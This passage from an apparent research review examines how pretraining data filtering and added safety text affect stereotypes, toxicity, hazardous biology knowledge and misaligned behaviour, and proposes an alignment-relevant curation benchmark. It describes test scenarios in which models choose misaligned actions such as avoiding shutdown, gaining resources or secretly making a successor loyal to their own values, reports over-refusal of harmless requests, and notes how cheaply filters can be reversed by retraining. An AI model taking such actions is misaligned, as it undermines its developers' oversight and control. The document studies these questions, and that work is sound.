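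The findings also seem to conflict on how much the dataset matters. The dataset was the best predictor in the study of 131 image models, whereas Yahia and colleagues found broadly similar bias profiles across recipes. The difference in the range of datasets probably explains much of this. The image datasets run from 12 million pairs to several billion and include very different sources, while the language recipes are all large, mostly English text collections, and every language model was trained on the same number of tokens.

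Stereotype scores seem to change less after pretraining than toxicity scores do, which is a practical advantage. In the OLMo 2 models, overall bias stayed about level through later training, although individual types of bias shifted. By contrast, post-training reversed the toxicity ranking in the experiment with 4chan data. However, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet measure which sentence a model assigns a higher probability, and an assistant can assign stereotyped sentences a high probability without writing them to users.

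### Weaknesses of the stereotype benchmarks

Many of the test items are poor. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) cites a 2021 critique by Blodgett and colleagues that catalogued 22 pitfalls in the two benchmarks. One StereoSet item on gender contrasts a "young" grandfather with an "old" one, which has nothing to do with gender. Another offers "caring" and "hate" as descriptions of a mother, so a model can choose correctly on grammar alone. *BanStereoSet* (2024), a Bangla version, corrected 58 sentences that compared unrelated groups or attributes and 47 whose stereotypes were harmless or irrelevant.

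CrowS-Pairs may be somewhat better than StereoSet. The paper that introduced it, *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), reports that crowd workers validated 80 percent of a sample of its items and 62 percent of a sample from StereoSet. Yahia and colleagues also used a later revision that fixed some of the pairs. But the benchmark's stereotypes are mainly American, as *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) points out, so its scores are weak evidence about prejudice elsewhere.

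StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs do not always give consistent results. When Zakizadeh and Pilehvar ran the gender items from both on a set of BERT-type models, the scores had a correlation of 0.325, which was not statistically significant. Correcting faulty items raised the correlation to 0.447. StereoSet's items are mostly about personality and CrowS-Pairs' are mostly about behaviour, so balancing the kinds of stereotype raised it to 0.667. The overall scores that Yahia and colleagues report for the 25 recipes correlate at about 0.65, so the two scores tend to rise together, but a filter can still look better on one benchmark and worse on the other.

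A score of 50 percent is also not a reliable neutral point. Before any training, Pythia 1B scored 57.8 percent on the gender pairs in CrowS-Pairs and 27.0 percent on the religion pairs. After training it scored 58.4 and 39.6. Training barely changed the gender score, even though the final value alone would suggest a learned stereotype. The religion score rose 12.6 points toward the stereotype, but because it was still below 50, it would be read as a preference for the anti-stereotype. The starting scores presumably come from details such as how the software splits words into tokens. Comparing a model with its own untrained version would be more informative than comparing it with 50.

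*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) replaced CrowS-Pairs' original scoring method because the probabilities that method used might not be well calibrated. Scores from papers that use different methods are therefore not directly comparable.

Question-answering tests can fail to measure bias in small models. Yahia and colleagues also tried BBQ, the multiple-choice bias test in DataComp-LM. OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters tended to pick particular answer letters regardless of the question, even after post-training. Since the stereotyped answers are spread evenly over the letters, a model that does this gets a bias score near zero whatever biases it has learned.

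### Cultural knowledge after filtering

A dataset can also lose information about particular cultures without becoming more stereotyped. Sabolčec and colleagues examined this risk when adapting English quality classifiers to more than 100 languages. They had a language model translate about 5 million web documents into English and scored the translations with those classifiers. They then trained a small network to predict the scores from multilingual embeddings of the original text. For comparison, they trained another version of the FineWeb-Edu classifier on English documents only, relying on the embeddings to transfer its standards to other languages. With both methods, they kept the top 10 percent of documents in each language.

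At 8 billion parameters, the English-only version fell behind on CulturalBench, a test of knowledge about different cultures.

| Data in the final training phase | CulturalBench, easy version |
|---|---|
| None (before this phase) | 57.6% |
| Selected by an existing multilingual classifier | 61.4% |
| Selected by the adapted classifier, English and multilingual training | 61.6% |
| Selected by the adapted classifier, English training only | 59.3% |

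At 1 billion parameters it did not fall behind. Models trained on data from these three classifiers scored 35.3, 36.0 and 35.3 percent, in the same order. This doesn't show that the problem appears only in larger models, because both the test and the training differed. The small models were tested on INCLUDE, which covers regional knowledge. Sabolčec and colleagues did not use CulturalBench for them because the scores were too volatile. Each small model learned a single language from scratch, while the large one was multilingual and had already seen 9.5 trillion tokens. The filters affected only the large model's last 63 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of its total.

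The gap of 2.3 points at 8 billion parameters is also uncertain. Across the four countries the paper reports, the English-only classifier did worse than the multilingual version for China and Brazil, the same for France, and better for Japan. The scores for China are all multiples of 1/59, which suggests about 59 questions, so the 5-point gap there would come from three answers. A loss is plausible, since a classifier trained only on English may misjudge page quality in other languages, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

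The CulturalBench comparison cannot show whether quality filtering itself reduces cultural knowledge, because it doesn't include a model that finished its training on unfiltered data. The INCLUDE results allow that comparison, and they are mildly reassuring. The adapted FineWeb-Edu filter raised the INCLUDE score of multilingual models with 1 billion parameters from 28.2 to 29.1 percent, and it also did slightly better than unfiltered data at 3 and 8 billion parameters. But regional knowledge gained much less than school-type science. The same filter raised the 1-billion-parameter model's score on ARC, a set of English science questions, from 38.8 to 49.0 percent.

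It probably helped that Sabolčec and colleagues kept the best tenth of pages within each language, so the filter could not replace pages in one language with pages in another. DataComp's CLIP-score filter, by contrast, ranks all languages together, and English captions passed it more than twice as often as other captions.

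## Experiments on hazardous knowledge and misaligned behaviour

Filtering can keep a language model from learning much about a dangerous subject, with little or no effect on its general test scores. Changing how a model tends to behave is harder. In one set of experiments, training only on the safest text made models comply with more harmful requests, while adding text that explained or demonstrated good behaviour made them comply with fewer.

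Most of the evidence comes from models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than current commercial ones.

### Filtering out biology related to weapons

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether filtering training data can prevent a model from learning biology relevant to weapons. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of DataComp-LM's data and then on 50 billion tokens of more specialised text. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so those given filtered data repeated a small part of it.

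The filter works in two stages. A word list flags any document that contains at least two listed terms, and it flagged 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training set. A small classifier then checks the flagged documents and clears those it labels harmless. Building and running both stages added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes everything the word list flags.

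The researchers used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts that are related to making weapons but less dangerous. They did not test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. A model can score 46 percent on the original test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so they dropped every question that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. In another version, with 1,076 questions, the model assigns a probability to each answer separately, without seeing the options together. Guessing gives about 25 percent on both versions.

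| Filter in main training | Filter in final phase | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Both stages | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but kept about half or more of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when the options were shown. This is perhaps because general biology knowledge or test-taking tricks can rule out some answers. The test format therefore strongly affects how much knowledge a filter appears to remove.

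The general average covers school and professional subjects, physical common sense, sentence completion and LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. The best filtered model beat the unfiltered one by 1.8 points, but nearly all of this came from a 7-point gain on LAMBADA. Only one model was trained per recipe, so the difference could easily be chance. A benchmark that ranked the five recipes by general ability would put them within 2.4 points of one another and would not show that one model knew much more about the filtered subject than the rest.

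The researchers also added false biology to the training data, on the theory that this would make models safer than filtering alone. Instead, it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that even incorrect text about biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

### How long the ignorance lasts

Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, so a filter is more useful if its effect survives later training. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Safeguards added after pretraining had lasted less than a tenth as long. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged but quickly undid the post-training safeguard used for comparison.

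Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone puts in its prompt. The filtered models did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. The researchers point out that this could be useful to developers who host their own models, because they could give only vetted users access to a database of sensitive research.

The effect of filtering also seems to grow with model size. Rathi and Radford removed medical text and found that their largest filtered model handled such text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing (a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown").

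Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same trend in models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein, and were scored by rank correlation with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for models trained with viral proteins and by 0.071 for those trained without them. On other proteins, both rose by about 0.23.

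That average combines very different results for different virus families. One family accounted for about three-quarters of the filtered 3-billion-parameter model's decline in ability to predict viral sequences, so the filter was much less effective for most of the others.

Further training on the removed sequences restored the lost performance at every model size. The cost rose with size but was only about $80 of computing even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100 if suitable text were already available. *Deep Ignorance* concedes that 10,000 steps is not very much, but argues that good data may be the real obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. "Durable" here means durable compared with post-training safeguards, and how long a filter holds in practice depends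 partly on how hard the removed data is to replace.

### Text about how AI systems behave

Web text contains many stories, news reports and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on them might learn that AIs behave this way. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 6.9-billion-parameter models, using the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model as the baseline.

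The misalignment test used 4,174 short scenarios, which a language model wrote from articles and textbooks on AI safety. Each scenario offers a choice of two actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its own successor and can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, is always one that would be useful for many different goals.

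Tice and colleagues put each question in eight formats, made up of four wordings with the answers in either order. If $Q$ is the set of questions and $F$ the set of formats, the misalignment score is

$$M = \frac{100}{|Q|\,|F|}\sum_{q\in Q}\sum_{f\in F}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{the model picks the misaligned action}\big]$$

For one model, the researchers filtered out documents about AI and documents with negative descriptions of other intelligent non-humans, such as the computer HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The filter flagged 9.3 percent of the main training data. They trained two other models on the unfiltered data plus artificial documents, about 1 percent of training, in which AI systems chose either the aligned or the misaligned action.

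These documents described situations like those in the 2,671 questions based on articles, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The 1,503 questions based on textbooks had no matching documents.

| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

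The large drop on the textbook questions shows that the model had not simply memorised answers to particular scenarios. But both sets of questions came from the same writer, covered the same field and offered two options, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would behave in a long task with tools.

The unfiltered model's 45 percent may also reflect only a weak preference for either answer. Every question appears in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50 percent. There is much better evidence that aligned examples create a strong preference for the aligned answer than that ordinary web text creates a preference for the misaligned one. Adding misaligned examples had a small effect on the article questions and none on the others.

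### What the added text cost

Tice and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as minimal, at 2 to 4 percentage points on average across seven tests, but scores on some tests fell much more. The model trained on aligned examples throughout fell from 85 to 74 percent on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, and from 66 to 55 percent on PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question. On the centred scale that DataComp-LM uses, where guessing scores 0, its PIQA score fell from 0.32 to 0.10.

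Adding the examples only near the end of training avoided most of the loss on ARC-Easy, but accuracy on MMLU fell from 53 to 47 percent. Chance may explain part of these changes, since only one model was trained with each recipe. Tice and colleagues also note that DataComp-LM's organisers had tuned their dataset on several of these tests, including MMLU, ARC-Easy and PIQA, so almost any addition might lower the scores. If so, safety data will tend to look harmful to capabilities in any curation benchmark that starts from a highly tuned dataset.

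### What remained after post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. With a standard prompt to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action in 34 percent of cases, and the model with aligned examples did so in 9 percent.

The model trained with misaligned examples ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one, much as toxic data made later detoxification easier in the experiment with 4chan posts. However, some models that received the misaligned examples only late in training stayed more misaligned after post-training.

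Timing mattered less for the aligned examples. After post-training, models trained on them from the start scored 13.2 percent, and models given about a tenth as much of this added text, only in the last 1 percent of training, scored 15.2 percent. A developer could therefore test this kind of data on an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

The post-training here did not include reinforcement learning or training in step-by-step reasoning, both of which are now common. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how much depends on the later stages of training. They used models of up to 110 billion parameters and invented a job in which the model assigns crews to trading ships. Between pretraining and instruction training, they trained one model on 190 million tokens about a charter for allocating the work fairly. They then fine-tuned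 it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and minimising cost led to the same choice.

When the two goals later conflicted, this model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. But when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2 percent) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, the rate fell to 13 percent. In conversation, the two versions showed similar knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about equally often, so a test limited to questions about the models' values would have missed the change.

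The charter documents also had less influence when Baines and colleagues replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. On a 26-billion-parameter model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points with supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points with reinforcement learning that used no written reasoning.

This is a single artificial task, and most conditions had one training run. Developers' results are mixed. According to Baines and colleagues, an OpenAI study from March 2026 found that the effects of such documents tended to disappear during reasoning training, while an Anthropic study from May found that documents about its model's constitution improved behaviour on new tasks and that the improvement could survive reinforcement learning. It seems that text about good behaviour can influence a finished model, but that a small amount of contrary training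 can cancel this influence.

### Rewriting harmful text instead of removing it

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared filtering out harmful text with several ways of using it. They scored web documents for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the data. They then gave every model instruction training that included refusals, and fine-tuned it on school mathematics. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model complied with after this fine-tuning.

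| Pretraining data | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of documents scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals based on documents scored 4 and 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus lessons on why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |

The rewritten documents keep the facts but add context. One turns a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. Maini and colleagues also trained a model with a warning tag scattered through harmful passages. During generation, the software discarded the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag. Together with the other data, this reduced compliance to about 8 percent.

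Maini and colleagues conclude that the model trained only on safe text never learned how to respond to harmful requests. That may be right, but the rise from 38.8 to 43.8 percent is small, and confirming it would require repeated runs. The size of each later gain may also depend on the order of the additions. The lessons came last, so nobody knows how well they would work without the refusals.

Straight after pretraining, the standard model completed 44 percent of harmful prompts and the safety-trained model 11 percent. The difference almost vanished after instruction training, when all the models had low rates, but reappeared after the mathematics training. Testing only the instruction-trained models would have made the choice of pretraining data look unimportant.

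### When to add safety data

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same kinds of data and the same size of model, but introduced the rewritten text and refusals either at the start of pretraining, after 20 percent of it, after 60 percent, or never. Until then, the models trained only on safe text.

The best starting point depended on how the finished model generated text. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20 or 60 percent gave the safest models immediately after pretraining, and starting after 20 percent worked best after fine-tuning on mathematics. When the software used warning tags to steer generation, starting at the beginning was best. Starting earlier also made it easier for a simple classifier to tell harmful text from safe text using the models' internal representations.

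Using safety data from the start did not reduce general ability. The average score over seven tests was 37.2 percent with it and 36.1 percent without any safety data. Most of that difference came from TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, where the scores were 12.7 and 6.0 percent. Discarding harmful documents may have also removed facts that the rewritten versions preserved.

Models that started training on safety data earlier also trained on more of it in total, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of timing and quantity. Sam and colleagues respond that more safety data did not consistently make models safer.

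In a cleaner test of timing, Lu and colleagues kept the amount fixed. They took a partly trained model with 1 billion parameters and continued its pretraining in six ways, each with 500 million tokens of one kind of text. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those answers. All six versions then had the same instruction training, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and the same preference training, which aimed at helpfulness and tended to wear refusals away. If $R$ is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, the loss is

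$$E = R_{\text{after instruction training}} - R_{\text{after preference training}}$$

The version that ended its pretraining on safety text lost 24.0 percentage points, compared with 32.2 for the version that ended on ordinary web text. Mathematics and a different selection of web text gave no protection, and text about values and the governance of AI models had no consistent benefit.

The order of the text mattered a great deal. The average loss over three tests was about 21 points when safety text followed web text, and about 36 when the same two sets came in the opposite order. This is consistent with the finding that safety data can start early, because every model that received such data in the experiment by Sam and colleagues kept receiving it until the end of pretraining.

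The same 500 million tokens of safety text gave less protection to models that had already trained on more data. The protection was 9.1 points when those tokens equalled about 1 percent of earlier training, 3.0 points when they equalled a tenth of a percent, and 0.5 points for a model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. A small experiment could therefore greatly exaggerate how much a fixed quantity of safety data would help in a large training run.

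The protected model also refused more harmless requests and lost about 0.9 points of general ability. A separate classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' answers were. The safety text preserved a tendency to refuse, which is only loosely related to being safe.

### Knowledge and propensity

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, suggest that, across these results, filtering appears to give durable protection when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a narrow scientific topic or a propensity such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests.

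This fits the distinction in *Deep Ignorance* between tendencies and precise knowledge. Technical facts come from a small part of the training data, so a model trained without those documents has no other way to learn them, but it can pick up rudeness or obedience from almost any text. The image model that produced unsafe pictures after training on none is a similar case.

The evidence for the knowledge half of the pattern is mixed. Casper and colleagues themselves cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model, and suggest that details of the filter may matter. The protein models are a stronger counterexample because the filter removed all viral proteins, yet a modest amount of further training restored the ability.

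Some of the evidence on propensities also counts against the proposed pattern. The preference for aligned actions survived post-training, and safety text at the end of pretraining slowed the loss of refusals. But in both cases the researchers added text, whereas the pattern is about removing it. Whether text was added or removed may explain as much as whether the target was knowledge or a propensity. Removing text worked for biology, and adding false biology failed. For harmful requests, adding refusals and explanations worked, and removing harmful text seemed to backfire. The main exception is that filtering out discussion of AI lowered the misalignment score from 45 to 31 percent, though this is hard to interpret if the baseline score partly reflected guessing.

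The tests of durability differ too. Researchers tested knowledge removal by fine-tuning models on the material the filter had removed, but mostly used mathematics or general helpfulness data to test refusals. *Deep Ignorance* provides the most direct link. It also fine-tuned the models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. This result supports the pattern, but those models were a quarter of the size of the biology-filtered ones and had different training data. A proper test would have to remove a field of knowledge from a dataset to train one model, remove a type of behaviour from the same dataset to train another, and put both through the same later training.

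Many risks also fall between the two categories. Casper and colleagues give the example of cybersecurity, where knowing how to attack a system is closely tied to knowing how to defend it.

### Few recipes and separate tests

Unlike a curation benchmark, each of these studies compares only a few datasets and uses its own measure of safety: biology questions, two-option scenarios, compliance with harmful requests, or phrases that signal a refusal. Their results can't show whether a dataset that does well on one measure does badly on another. For instance, removing biology from the training data might make a model refuse less often, or safety lessons might teach it some of the hazardous facts they discuss.

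Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. The models from *Deep Ignorance* and *Alignment Pretraining* are public and share an architecture, so anyone could test the biology-filtered models on the misalignment questions without further training.

Several of the studies also share authors, so they are less independent than they may appear. Kyle O'Brien co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, *Alignment Pretraining* and the paper that proposes the pattern. *Safety Pretraining* and the study of timing come from largely the same team. Groups using other methods have not yet repeated most of the results, though the shared authorship is no reason to distrust them.

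None of these studies report effects on stereotypes or dialect in their main results, though the filters are broad enough to affect both. A word list that flags one document in twelve for disease-related terms could remove a disproportionate share of writing from places where those diseases are common, but nobody has published its pass rates by region.

The starting datasets make such effects hard to detect. *Deep Ignorance* and *Alignment Pretraining* began with DataComp-LM's data, and the 1.7-billion-parameter safety models were trained largely on FineWeb-Edu. The audit by Deas and colleagues found very little African American Language in both datasets, so a safety filter that discarded what remains would barely change the results.

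## What a curation benchmark relevant to alignment would measure

No published curation benchmark measures all the side effects that audits and training experiments have found, but organisers could build most of such a benchmark from existing tests. *SELECT* (Feuer, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which compares ways of collecting training images, offers a precedent for its structure. *SELECT* reports statistics on each dataset, such as how evenly it covers the classes, alongside the accuracy of models trained on it and their accuracy after fine-tuning on 11 other tasks. Dataset statistics alone can mislead. One set of generated images had a higher Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality, than the real photographs in ImageNet, although models trained on ImageNet were more accurate.

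A benchmark relevant to alignment could keep these three layers but use different tests. Most of the tests in the table come from the studies named beside them. The decision to combine them and most of the choices about how to pair and score them are this report's inferences, since nobody has yet run such a benchmark.

| Outcome | Candidate test | Main weakness | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rates by group and dialect | Run the filter on texts of known origin, such as self-described websites and dialect transcripts | Misses people who don't describe themselves online; shows nothing about the model | Lucy and colleagues; Deas and colleagues |
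| Worst-group accuracy | Dollar Street by income and GeoDE by region; for text, prediction error on each dialect | The gap between groups can widen while the worst group improves | DataComp; the text version is an inference |
| Toxic generation | Sample 25 continuations per prompt and check whether any is toxic | Depends on the classifier that judges them | Longpre and colleagues |
| Toxicity detection | Fine-tune on labelled examples, then test on hate speech written to fool classifiers | Labels reflect the annotators' idea of toxicity | Longpre and colleagues |
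| Stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, compared with the untrained model | Faulty items; mainly American stereotypes | Yahia and colleagues; the comparison is an inference |
| Hazardous knowledge | WMDP-Bio with the answer options hidden, repeated after retraining on the removed subject | Measures facts, not the ability to cause harm | *Deep Ignorance* |
| Misaligned behaviour | Two-option scenarios, plus harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them | Choosing an answer is not the same as acting in a long task | Tice and colleagues; Maini and colleagues; Lu and colleagues |

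Improving some of these outcomes can worsen others. A curator can reduce toxic generation but make the model worse at detecting toxicity, lower a stereotype score by removing most informal writing, or make a model refuse harmful requests by making it refuse nearly everything. A benchmark should therefore report each outcome alongside the one it may worsen.

Pass rates should cover the whole path from crawl to training set, including any cleaning the organisers do before the contest. The organisers can publish these rates without releasing the material they removed.

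Worst-group accuracy needs a new test for language models, because DataComp-LM's headline scores do not break capability down by group. One option is to measure how well a model predicts transcripts in several dialects. Some transcripts are harder to predict than others because of their topics or names, so the fair comparison is with a model trained on the unfiltered pool. If $\ell_g(d)$ is the prediction error on dialect $g$ after training on dataset $d$, the measure would be

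$$\max_g\big[\ell_g(d)-\ell_g(\text{pool})\big]$$

This is the largest loss the filter causes for any dialect. Measuring whether the model understands questions in that dialect would need a separate test.

A benchmark should report stereotype scores separately for each type of bias and each test. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained with and without the Reddit portion of the Dolma corpus. Removing Reddit brought gender scores closer to 50 percent on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, but race scores moved in opposite directions on the two tests, which an average would hide.

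The hazardous-knowledge test works only if the model trained on unfiltered data scores clearly above chance, because otherwise every dataset looks safe. To measure misaligned behaviour, the benchmark should pair the two-option scenarios with at least one task in which the model has to act, since Baines and colleagues showed that questions about a model's values can miss a large change in what it does.

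### Testing before and after post-training

The benchmark would test each model as a base model and again after a round of post-training that is identical for every dataset. It would report both values for each measure and the change between them. The main reason to test at both stages is that comparisons between datasets looked quite different at different stages in experiments by Li and colleagues and by Maini and colleagues.

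The second test seems less necessary for stereotypes than for toxicity, but it would still be informative. Yahia and colleagues measured how much more probability three base models assigned to stereotyped sentences than to anti-stereotyped ones, then repeated the measurement on the post-trained versions. After post-training, the preference for stereotypes about professions grew by 14.1 percent in OLMo 2 and 9.7 percent in Qwen2.5, but shrank by 8.9 percent in Llama 3.2. The direction of the change may well depend on the post-training method.

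The benchmark should use two training recipes, one with supervised fine-tuning alone and one that adds direct preference optimisation. A further round of fine-tuning on harmless data, such as the school mathematics Maini and colleagues used, would test whether any safety gain lasts.

### Three ways to rank the datasets

Suppose that $C(d)$ is the capability score of dataset $d$, and $M_1(d)$ to $M_k(d)$ are its results on the side-effect measures, all expressed so that higher is better. The simplest rule is a weighted average:

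$$S(d)=w_0\,C(d)+\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j\,M_j(d),\qquad \sum_{j=0}^{k}w_j=1$$

DataComp's score is a weighted average with equal weights. A second rule picks the most capable dataset among those that stay within a limit $L_j$ on every side effect:

$$d^*=\arg\max_d\,C(d)\quad\text{subject to}\quad M_j(d)\ge L_j\ \text{ for every } j$$

The third option is to publish a Pareto front instead of a single winner. One dataset dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure, capability included, and better on at least one. The front consists of the datasets that no other dataset dominates:

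$$P=\{\,d:\ \text{no } d' \text{ dominates } d\,\}$$

The three datasets in this example are invented.

| Invented dataset | Capability | Worst-group accuracy | Non-toxic outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 40 | 80 |
| B | 64 | 52 | 78 |
| C | 62 | 51 | 76 |

With a weight of 0.6 on capability and 0.2 on each of the others, A scores highest at 66.0, followed by B at 64.4 and C at 62.6. If the minimums are 50 for worst-group accuracy and 75 for non-toxic outputs, A is excluded and B ranks first. The Pareto front contains A and B but not C, because B scores higher than C on every measure. It does not rank A against B.

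Each rule has a weakness. The winner under the weighted average depends on weights that nobody can derive from data. If the two side effects share the remaining weight equally, A wins when capability has more than about 45 percent of the total, and B wins when it has less. The ranking also depends on the units, because a measure on which datasets differ by 20 points affects it far more than one on which they differ by two. And a large enough gain in capability can offset any loss to a particular group, as in DataComp's average.

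Limits prevent that trade, but a tiny difference in score can then disqualify a dataset, as when the limit is 50 and one scores 49.9. Entrants also gain nothing by improving beyond the limit. If the organisers set the worst-group limit at 53, none of the three datasets qualifies. They are less likely to set an impossible limit, and can explain its meaning more easily, if they define each limit relative to a reference, such as no more than one point worse than the unfiltered pool.

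A Pareto front requires neither weights nor limits, but with many measures it excludes few datasets. Suppose 25 datasets are compared on ten unrelated measures. The chance that a given dataset beats another on all ten is 1 in 1,024, so more than 97 percent of the datasets would be on the front. Real measures are correlated, which would make the front smaller, but it could still include useless datasets. For example, a dataset of random characters would produce a model with no hazardous knowledge, so another dataset could exclude it from the front only if its model had none either.

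For a safety benchmark, limits seem the best basis for the headline ranking, with every score and the Pareto front published beside it so that readers can apply their own limits. This choice depends on values as much as statistics, and a developer who regards all the measures as interchangeable would reasonably prefer the weighted average.

### How many training runs a comparison takes

Because scores vary with the random seed, a single run per dataset cannot settle a close comparison. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose the number of runs for experiments in reinforcement learning. A standard formula for comparing two averages also works for datasets. To detect a true difference of $\Delta$ points, each dataset needs about

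$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds, $\alpha$ is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and $1-\beta$, the power, is the chance of detecting a real one. The $z$ terms are points on the normal curve. With the usual choices of 5 percent significance and 80 percent power they are 1.96 and 0.84, and the squared sum is 7.85.

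The overall CrowS-Pairs score had a standard deviation of 1.21 points across seeds. Detecting a one-point difference therefore takes about 23 runs per dataset ($2\times1.21^2\times7.85$), and detecting a three-point difference takes about 3.

| Measure | Seed standard deviation | Runs for 1 point | Runs for 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, overall | 0.84 | 12 | 2 |
| CrowS-Pairs, overall | 1.21 | 23 | 3 |
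| CrowS-Pairs, physical appearance | about 6.3 | about 620 | about 70 |

The last standard deviation is a rough estimate from the range of 19.44 points that Yahia and colleagues report over ten seeds. Ten values from a normal distribution span about 3.1 standard deviations on average, so we divide the range by 3.1. The same method gives 1.28 for the overall score, which has a range of 3.94 points, close to the measured 1.21. All these figures come from models with 410 million parameters, and larger models may be more or less noisy.

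The formula also treats the standard deviation as known. A t-test, which estimates it from the runs, needs about 24 runs to detect a one-point difference and 4 to detect a three-point difference. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends estimating the noise with a small pilot, such as ten seeds. Experimenters should then choose the smallest difference they care about and use it with the noise estimate to calculate the number of runs.

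Measuring fairness can take more runs than measuring capability. In *Your fairness may vary* (2021), changing only the seed of a toxic-text classifier moved its accuracy between 0.79 and 0.80, but a measure of unequal error rates across religious groups ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found a smaller difference, with scores on tests of cognitive biases varying somewhat more across three seeds than MMLU scores. An organiser who chose the number of runs based on capability scores would probably choose too few.

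Limits require a different statistical test, because the benchmark has to show that a dataset is not much worse than the reference. Failing to find a difference doesn't show this, since an experiment with two runs will miss most differences. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, recommend choosing a margin in advance and calling two methods equivalent only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for their difference lies within it. They had previously compared two training methods with two runs each. Given the noise in that comparison, the chance of certifying equivalence was about 3 percent, and reaching 80 percent would have taken about 12 runs per method even if the methods were identical.

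Checking that harm stays within a limit requires only the one-sided version of this test, which replaces $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ with $z_{1-\alpha}$ (1.64) and $\Delta$ with the distance between the true difference and the margin. With a margin of one point on CrowS-Pairs, showing that the filter is within the margin takes about 19 runs per dataset if the filter has no effect, and 73 if it makes the score half a point worse, which is still acceptable.

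Each added limit makes a harmless dataset more likely to fail. A harmless dataset with an 80 percent chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only an 11 percent chance of passing all ten. If every measure were as noisy as CrowS-Pairs and the filter had no effect, raising the chance of passing all ten to 80 percent would take about 40 runs per dataset. Organisers could reasonably set limits on fewer, broader measures and publish the other results for information.

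Knopov and Shvai explain that repeated training reduces the uncertainty about how two methods compare on a particular set of test items, but not about whether those items represent the wider problem. Adding test items has the opposite limitation, because it does not reduce the variation between seeds.

### Whether cheap runs predict expensive ones

Small models make repeated runs practical, but the results are useful only if small models rank datasets in the same order as large ones. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* tested this for capability with 23 data recipes and models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters. It tuned the larger models' training settings separately for each dataset, as a developer would. The rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 when the small models used common learning rates, which set how far each training step moves a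 model's weights. It rose above 0.92 when the small models used much lower learning rates.

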